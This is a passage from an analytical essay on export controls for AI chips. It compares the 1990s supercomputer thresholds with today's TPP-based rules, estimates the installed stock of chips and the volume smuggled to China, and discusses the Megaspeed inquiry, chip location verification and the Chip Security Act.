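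The officer knows most about the defence contractor's purpose, because the company's accounts mention defence. If the club wants to keep chips from that country's armed forces, the officer can refuse this order with some confidence. But a weapons programme that expects a refusal has good reason to apply through the university or rent from the cloud company instead, so checking the buyer works best against armed forces that buy in their own name.

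## Can control lists keep up with chips that improve every year?

A control list is easiest to maintain when the items on it stay the same. Thiodiglycol has the same formula as when armies first made mustard gas from it, and uranium enriched to 20% is no more useful to a bomb-maker than it was in 1975. The groups that keep the nuclear and chemical lists add new precursors and better machine tools from time to time, but most of their old entries remain correct. Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. The 8-bit speed of its leading chip rose sevenfold between 2020 and 2024, or about 64% a year.

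None of the three clubs had to deal with growth like that, but Western governments did when they tried to control computer exports during the Cold War and the decade after it.

### From named machines to a number

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, and by 1989 its seventeen members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as an informal arrangement that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against communist countries. But it was stricter than today's export control groups, because a member could block another member's sale.

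Until the mid-1980s, almost every computer sold to a communist country needed approval, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Then companies around the world began making personal computers by the million, and nobody could track where they all went. In January 1985, the US Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT.

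Supercomputers were still rare enough to control, but Japanese companies had begun to make them too. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they identified by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a threshold of 195 MTOPS. One MTOPS is a million theoretical operations per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers, much as total processing performance (TPP) is for AI chips. The new threshold was barely above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the mid-1970s, and desktop workstations soon counted as supercomputers. In February 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, challenged President Clinton in person to raise the limit.

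From 1996, the levels in the table are those for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically banned.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Who proposed the level |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | The United States and Japan, jointly |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The Clinton administration wanted 2,000; Japan accepted 1,500 |
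| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | The Clinton administration, relying on the Stanford study |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | The Clinton administration |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 civilian | The Clinton administration |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The Clinton administration |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | President Clinton, who also said he favoured ending the controls |
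| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | The Bush administration, after a letter from the computer industry |

The threshold thus rose nearly a thousandfold in about a decade. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, gives the later steps. It also reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 civilian limit, many of them would have needed an export licence for China.

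The increases came at very uneven intervals. The 1996 levels stood for three and a half years, and then the government announced five increases in thirty months. Goodman and colleagues had seen this pattern before 1996, when officials tended to put off a review until industry pressure became intense, which left manufacturers working under an outdated limit.

### When a threshold makes sense

The Stanford study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned, offered a way to choose the threshold. A computer control makes sense only between two levels of performance. The same reasoning applies to any technology that improves quickly.

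The lower level is the computing power that an excluded state can get anyway, from its own industry or from computers too common to trace. Goodman and colleagues judged how traceable a computer was from its size, its price, the number sold, how it was sold and how easily an owner could upgrade it. They also assumed that control was lost about two years after launch, when the first buyers began to replace their machines and the makers no longer knew where the old ones went. A threshold below this level burdens exporters without keeping computing power from excluded states.

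The upper level is the least computing power needed to carry out a dangerous task usefully. If the threshold is above this, a buyer can perform the task on a computer that needs no licence. Speed often matters, because a computer that takes a month to crack a code may be useless if the message matters only today.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower level at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks needed at least about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as defending ships against missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold could therefore be set between 5,000 and 7,000, but they expected the lower level to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Better algorithms were also reducing the computing power each task required. Only new and more demanding military tasks could keep the gap open, so they recommended a review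 at least every twelve months.

Three years later, a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to name an extremely important task that a hostile country could carry out, but only with a computer that governments could still control.

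The framework was better than the evidence for its numbers. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found no empirical support for the claim that computers of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control. GAO also found that the study had not assessed, as it was supposed to, what countries such as China could do with the machines. The study's main author replied that the US government had never collected the necessary data.

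### Too strict and too loose

The US government set its threshold for computer exports too low and then made it slow to change. In 1996 it began requiring licences to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, although its own study considered computers twice as fast uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the figure, but Congress then wrote it into law. From 1998 officials had to inspect in person every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to the middle group of countries, and the president could raise the notification level only after a six-month wait. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for machines that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

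The civilian limit had the opposite problem. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. After 1996 exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, which was often hard to tell in Russia or China. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million. Russia eventually agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

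The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was also too loose, or at least too early. The Bush administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling servers of that speed by early 2002. When auditors asked the ten, only Unisys was making one, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Commerce officials had relied largely on what the industry told them. A government that fears acting too late may rely on forecasts, and those best able to make them usually want to sell the product.

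By then a threshold for single computers missed much of the problem, because engineers could link many ordinary machines into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that clusters of freely available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for one machine was 28,000. Such clusters were good enough for many tasks, although they were harder to run than to build and, according to a 2001 Defense Department analysis, did not match a true supercomputer.

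The unit of measurement, MTOPS, was also outdated, because it overstated ordinary processors compared with the specialised ones in the best supercomputers. In 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's much looser successor, unanimously accepted a replacement proposed by the United States and Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, and gives a cluster with ordinary network links the same rating as a single one of its computers. Both choices were sensible for the scientific computing of the time. But AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a processor that handled only those would score zero however fast it was, so BIS needed another measure for AI chips.

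### The chip thresholds since 2022

BIS introduced that measure on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it met two thresholds. Its score, calculated much like today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The data-transfer threshold was aimed at large training runs.

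Nvidia's A100 exchanged data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in March 2023. It had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, but its slower links made it legal to export. BIS later acknowledged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

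In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links. From then on, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined several small, efficient chips that each stayed below 4,800. A data-centre chip also came under control if it met either of these conditions, which Export Compliance Daily sets out:

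- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia designed three more chips for China. Their scores, calculated from published specifications, show how closely it followed the rule.

| Chip | TPP | Density | How it avoided control |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP just under 2,400, density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density just under 3.2 |
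| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP just under 1,600 |

The H20 mattered most because its memory, which the rule did not measure, made it good for running models, a growing part of AI companies' work. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, now needed a licence. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government reversed course and said it would grant licences.

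The first version of the line therefore lasted a year, the second eighteen months, and the third about three months. The case-by-case review that BIS began in January 2026 limits memory speed as well as TPP.

The first two versions of the rule failed because Nvidia improved whatever they did not measure, not because ordinary products caught up with a fixed number, as happened with the computer thresholds of the 1990s. BIS then added the missing measure. Lind and Mastanduno would expect the rule to widen, since COCOM's lists also grew. That growth made the lists harder to enforce and encouraged suppliers to defect.

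The Stanford test is easier to apply to a single computer than to AI chips, because an AI developer needs many thousands of chips. Huawei's 910C is well above the 4,800 line, so a Chinese buyer can in principle get such a chip at home, but Huawei cannot supply as many as a developer needs. The lower level for AI chips therefore depends on the total computing power an excluded state can assemble, which a threshold for one chip does not measure.

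### How quickly a fixed line goes stale

Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 30% a year. Suppose BIS left the line at 4,800 and applied it to every chip, including those for games. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a gaming card that went on sale in 2025 for about $550, has a TPP of just under 2,000. If the card that $550 buys improved by 30% a year, it would reach the line after

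years = ln(4,800 ÷ 2,000) ÷ ln(1.30) ≈ 3.3

where ln is the natural logarithm. An ordinary gaming card would then need a licence from some time in 2028. The date could well be later, because the similar card that Nvidia sold in 2023 scored almost as high. Expensive gaming cards are already over the line. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, went on sale within a week of the October 2022 rule.

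If the best permitted chip is as good value as any other when BIS sets the line but never improves, a buyer who can get only permitted chips falls further behind each year. At the same growth rate, an unrestricted buyer gets 30% more for each dollar every year.

| Years after the line is set | TPP of a $550 gaming card | What the restricted buyer pays for the same computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 1.3 times as much |
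| 2 | 3,400 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 4,400 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 5,700 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 7,400 | 3.7 times |

Both columns grow at the same rate, so BIS cannot have one effect without the other. By the time the restricted buyer pays 2.4 times as much, the line has reached ordinary gaming cards. If BIS then raises the line to exempt those cards, as American officials repeatedly did for desktop computers, the restricted buyer can get better chips too. BIS can postpone the choice by writing separate rules for gaming cards and data-centre chips, but only while nobody can easily use one in place of the other.

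The handicap is larger for buyers short of space, electricity or networking equipment, because chip speed has grown faster than performance per dollar. If chip speed grows 64% a year, the best chip on sale is less than a quarter as fast as the best one three years later.

The line could also move automatically. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. A chip club might, for example, permit any chip up to a quarter of the speed of the best one on general sale. At recent growth rates this would keep restricted buyers a little under three years behind:

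lag = ln(4) ÷ ln(1.64) ≈ 2.8 years

Exporters would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to lobby for an increase. But the permitted chips would keep getting faster, so the club would be committing to supply in 2029 roughly the chips it refuses to supply in 2026. An index would also work only as long as it measured the right features, and one based on arithmetic speed alone would not have restricted the H20's memory.

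### Which procedure is fast enough?

The nuclear group and the Australia Group change their lists by consensus, and each member must then change its own rules. Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, notes that larger memberships have made agreement harder and that technologies such as AI make it difficult for the groups to adopt controls in time. The Wassenaar Arrangement also needs consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition. According to CSIS, Wassenaar members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. The speed of the leading AI chip would more than quadruple in three years.

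The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are faster because a vote can bind everyone. Even so, the secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and an adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice. The process therefore takes about a year at best, or one generation of chips. The parties could tolerate this delay because CFC-11 did not change while they waited. Under the same rules, a chip club could have raised or lowered the TPP threshold through an adjustment, but it might have needed a slower amendment to start measuring memory, as the Protocol does to add a new gas.

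Small groups have agreed faster. The United States and Japan took about four months to agree on the 1991 threshold. They began talks on a new threshold in October 1993 and finished in December, and the American rule followed in February. Only two governments had to agree, and both had supercomputer makers who wanted a higher limit. Five chip-supplying countries that wanted a lower limit would probably take longer, but they could still revise it every year if they agreed beforehand to decide by majority.

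A single government can act faster still. BIS's chip control took effect two weeks after publication in October 2022, and its letter on the H20 needed no public rule. Yet BIS took a year to close the gap that the A800 had exposed within weeks. Officials had to notice what the new chips could do, agree on a better measure and overcome objections from companies that were earning money under the old one, even though the legal procedure was fast enough.

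Deciding quickly also has a drawback, because a government that can ban a chip in April and allow it again in July gives its partners little reason to copy the ban. Other suppliers might accept faster decisions more readily if the club made them on a fixed date each year and let a member impose temporary controls in between, which would lapse unless the other members confirmed them. The club could also require companies to submit any new data-centre chip for review before first selling it to an excluded state. Officials would then judge each chip as a whole, somewhat as the United States and Japan did when they listed supercomputers by name, and a company would gain less by designing a chip just below a published threshold. This is practical because few companies design leading AI chips, though they would probably complain of arbitrary decisions, as the supercomputer makers did.

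### How fast chips can help a club

Rapid improvement also helps suppliers, because a buyer they refuse falls behind without the suppliers doing anything more. Old centrifuge designs, by contrast, remain dangerous. Iran enriched much of its uranium with the IR-1, whose design dates from the 1970s, and the amount needed for a bomb has not grown since then. A company competing to build leading AI models has to keep buying newer chips, so a chip club gets another chance to refuse it each year.

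COCOM offers some evidence for this. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. If AI chips keep improving at their recent pace, a buyer two years behind would have chips about 40% as fast as the best, and a buyer five years behind less than a tenth as fast. Lind and Mastanduno also cite the historian Chris Miller, who argues that the Soviet policy of copying American chips kept the country behind, because American chips had improved by the time the copies were ready.

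Lind and Mastanduno doubt that this will work as well against China. Soviet buyers and spies obtained a lot of Western technology, but they think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not put that technology to good use. Chinese companies can use the technology they obtain, and they are also developing their own.

Falling behind also matters less when the buyer has a fixed task. American engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced US fighter of its day, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 a new desktop computer was at least six times as powerful.

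## What can a club do about chips already sold or smuggled?

A club that stops selling chips to a country cannot directly control the chips it sold there before or those that smugglers bring in. The installed stock, meaning chips already sold and in working order, keeps running regardless of what the club later decides. Each of the regimes for nuclear materials, CFCs and chemical precursors also began with a stock that its rules on new supplies did not cover.

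### Who owns the stock

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million and estimated that those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents, about 16 million were running at the end of the year if buyers took three months to install their chips, or about 12 million if they took six.

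The stock of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI expected it to double or triple in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's results fit that forecast. If each processor sold for $40,000 and was as fast as a B200, the company's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 added about 6 million H100-equivalents, nearly a third of what all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

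Epoch AI calculated from company accounts and analysts' estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and counts chips by country instead of by owner. It puts China's share of the compute added since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%.

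This concentration would help a government locate existing chips, because it could start with five companies, all under American law. CFCs, by contrast, sat in hundreds of millions of refrigerators, cars and buildings. But many smaller owners in many countries hold the other 29% of the chip stock. That share is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, about twice the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has from all sources.

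### How the earlier regimes treated their stocks

The Montreal Protocol limits new supplies of CFCs but hardly regulates existing ones, such as the gas already inside a refrigerator. Owners could keep using their equipment until it wore out, and much of the gas leaked into the air. Some governments added their own rules. The United States banned technicians from releasing CFCs during repairs from 1992, and from 2002 the European Union required its members to recover the gas from the insulating foam of scrapped refrigerators. Britain had too few plants that could do this, and old refrigerators piled up around the country. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the CFCs still in equipment and foam could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years if nobody recovered them. The parties could accept this because the stock would shrink once factories stopped adding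 to it.

Nuclear stocks hardly shrink by themselves, because uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. The world has about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as roughly enough for a bomb, so the total would make tens of thousands of bombs. Nearly all of it belongs to states that already have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines govern exports and do not address these existing stocks.

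Governments reduced these stocks through separate deals. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons programme, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. The last delivery arrived in 2013. The United States started a programme in 1978 to convert research reactors to less enriched fuel. The United States and Russia also took back much of the highly enriched fuel they had supplied to other countries. Removing these stocks took decades and needed the owners' consent.

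The Australia Group had no authority over chemical weapons that states already possessed, but the Chemical Weapons Convention obliged its members to declare their arsenals and destroy them under inspection. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. As Syria showed, inspectors could only watch the destruction of what a government had declared or what they had found.

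In all three cases, the rules covered new supplies, and the old stock was left to leakage, a purchase or a disarmament treaty. Some proposed treaties would cover existing AI chips by registering them. A chip club's need for such a treaty depends on how fast the stock of chips grows.

### How quickly new sales outweigh old ones

Suppose a club gains control of all new sales on a certain date, and nobody retires any chips. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of the world's compute that escapes the club after *t* years is

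old share = 1 ÷ g^t

If the stock of chips triples every year, a third of the chips are more than a year old and a ninth are more than two years old.

| Growth of the stock | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Grows 30% a year | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Sales stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

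If a club had taken control of new sales at the end of 2025, it would therefore control most of the world's compute within a year at recent growth rates. Nuclear suppliers could not expect the same, because the world's stock of highly enriched uranium hardly grows. But if chip production were halted altogether, the old chips would remain the whole stock, and an agreement that ignored them would leave all existing compute uncontrolled.

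A club cares more about the chips in excluded states than about the world total. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for China's lawful holdings to Epoch AI's for smuggled chips gives about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of imported chips in China at the end of 2025, or 5 or 6% of the world stock. If China had received no more after that, and the world stock tripled twice by the end of 2027, those chips would then make up about 0.6% of it.

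Those chips would still do everything they could do in 2025. A tenth of them, linked into one cluster, could finish a training run five times the size of GPT-4's in less than a month. The chips would be just as useful for a task that needs a fixed amount of computing, such as running a model that finds weaknesses in software.

How long the old stock matters then depends on how long chips keep working. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) offers some evidence on failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, a yearly rate of about nine faults per 100 chips. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, about half the chips would still work after seven years, and technicians can fix many faults by restarting or repairing the machine.

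Companies' accounts suggest a similar lifetime. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years. Amazon shortened the period for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80, a 2014 chip, until 2023. Two-year-old machines are still in great demand. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Epoch AI reports that the deal is worth up to $15 billion a year and that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30%.

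Owners often replace chips before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A B200 does nearly three times as many operations per watt as an A100. An owner with plenty of power and no access to new chips has less reason to replace old ones, so chips in an excluded country will probably stay in use longer than chips in California. When American companies replace their chips, the old ones may enter the second-hand market, where they are harder for a club to track. A club would probably need to watch a stock of chips for about a decade, which is much shorter than for uranium, since uranium stays dangerous indefinitely.

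### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Diversion adds chips to an excluded state's stock even after a club stops selling to it. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were diverted to China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world stock and a third of the compute located in China, or about a fifth if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are included.

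The estimate comes from two calculations of the same quantity. One starts from chips that left lawful channels outside China. Epoch AI collected the known allegations from court documents and journalism, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

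A simplified version shows how much depends on that last step. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, the US Justice Department has charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. If three-quarters of the chips in the Supermicro case reached China, along with half of those missing from Megaspeed and all of those in the smaller cases, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which gives

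190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

This is fairly close to the full calculation's 530,000. A detection rate of 10% would give about 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000.

The other calculation starts from the sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers, which journalists had estimated from visits and online marketplaces, by the number of chips each one sells. The model uses a range of 20 to 200 dealers for 2025 and, in most periods, about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then adds an estimate for companies that smuggle chips for their own use without a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

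The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but the ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway. The detection rate is the weakest part. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had nothing closer, and gives the upper end of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Most of the allegations have not yet been tested in court.

The other published estimates don't provide independent confirmation either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It put their share of the training compute China acquired that year at 1 to 40%, with a median of 10%. ChinaTalk based its figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's count of dealers follows the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market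 in 2024, all three may be wrong in the same direction.

The trend matters to a club as much as the total. According to Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, about as fast as the world's purchases of new compute. It grew partly because smugglers switched to newer, faster chips and partly because the United States stopped H20 sales for three months, which left buyers looking for alternatives. To keep their 3% share while the stock tripled again, smugglers would have had to move about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That would be hard to hide, and the recent cases have disrupted several of the largest operations.

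### A gap in the customs records

Trade statistics provide a different kind of evidence. Exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so their figures should roughly match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to a September 2026 study that Epoch AI summarises.

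At the prices in the two big diversion cases, $3.2 billion would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That fits within the wider estimate, though Epoch AI may already have counted some of these chips. The evidence is indirect. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, for example because the importer records where goods were made and the exporter records only their next stop. A customs category for servers also does not identify the processors inside. Still, a sixfold difference is large, and Malaysia was already under suspicion. Its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

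Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under American export control, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, even when the other side concealed the shipment. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit trade, found restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government procurement records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Although the number is tiny, these records are some of the firmest evidence about who uses the chips.

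CFC smuggling in the 1990s happened under opposite conditions. The United States taxed CFCs heavily from 1990 and ended nearly all production for its own use by 1996, while factories in Russia and the developing world could still make them cheaply. The demand came from equipment already in use, because American drivers wanted the gas to refill the air conditioners of older cars. The illegal trade in the mid-1990s is estimated at around 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide, or about 2% of world production in 1986. Smugglers often passed off new gas as recycled gas, which was still legal to import.

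American customs officers wanted to stop these imports, and prosecutors won convictions in dozens of cases. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to license their imports and exports of controlled gases, which made it easier to compare countries' records. The smuggling shrank as Russia closed its CFC factories, with foreign money, and as the old cars were scrapped.

A chip club can copy the comparison of records, but it cannot count on the importing country to help. The nuclear suppliers had the same problem with Pakistan, whose government was the buyer. China has restricted some imports of Nvidia chips to protect its own chipmakers, so its customs officers may become stricter, but protectionism would not help a club for long. Chip smuggling also lacks the natural end that CFC smuggling had, because Chinese demand for compute is growing. The club has a small advantage in that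 chips need no refills, so the old stock does not create a steady illegal trade.

### The Megaspeed case

Counting chips can reveal how many are unaccounted for, as the Megaspeed inquiry shows. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 processors, mostly of recent types, is the largest of its kind in the public record.

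Nuclear inspectors do the same sum. They add up what has entered a plant, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find there. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole numbers and each has its own identity. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But unlike the nuclear system, the chip system has no inspector with a right to enter and a duty to count.

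A gap in the count does not prove smuggling, because the missing chips could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore models the share that reached China as anywhere from none to all. The official inquiry has been slow. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, federal agents inspected the company's premises and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments publicly confirmed the investigation only on 16 November 2026, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

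Nvidia's decision did not entirely cut Megaspeed off. The company kept importing Nvidia hardware after June 2025, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the average price of Megaspeed's other purchases, $787 million would buy about 23,000 processors. Nvidia sells much of its output through server makers, so a refusal by Nvidia alone may not stop a buyer whose other suppliers still have stock.

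### Why chips are hard to find

A server with eight H100s looks much like other servers, and a customs officer can't identify it with a radiation detector, only by inspecting the inside or the paperwork. Ten thousand H100s, worth about $300 million, weigh about 160 tonnes in their servers and would take up perhaps a dozen shipping containers.

However, radiation detectors help less with nuclear material than one might expect. Highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, and shielding hides much of the signal. In 2002 and 2003, ABC News journalists shipped depleted uranium, a harmless stand-in, into American ports without the authorities noticing. Most known seizures of weapons-usable material have come from informants and undercover police. Nuclear safeguards work mainly because inspectors monitor the material at production and storage sites.

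Chips have one property that uranium lacks. A chip in use usually has a network connection, so it can answer a message. Location verification builds on this. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

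maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres if the signal travelled through fibre, or at most 750 if it travelled by radio at the full speed of light. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

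A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, as long as its secret key is safe. If someone extracts the key, another machine near the server could reply in the chip's place. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, and a chip that does not reply could be in China, in a warehouse or broken.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University, compares ways of checking a chip's location by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It concludes that the best option would be a central system of such messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. This would cost less than inspecting every chip, especially as the number of chips grows. The paper recommends that a certified third party run the servers,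 to avoid conflicts of interest, and that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

CSET expects such a system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It could shorten the delay before anyone notices that a chip is gone, though it would not bring back one that has already reached China. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's staff had to visit the sites to find out what was there. With regular checks, 50,000 chips that stopped responding would have stood out within days, and an investigator could have asked to see them before the company bought more.

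### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted them. Exporters would also have to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they cannot confirm.

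The text leaves the choice of mechanism open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, statements by the companies themselves, and signals that show a chip's location. These differ greatly in strength. For example, a statement from Megaspeed that all its chips were in Malaysia would have been weak evidence of where they were.

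The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it already offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for American audits. Three days later, Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

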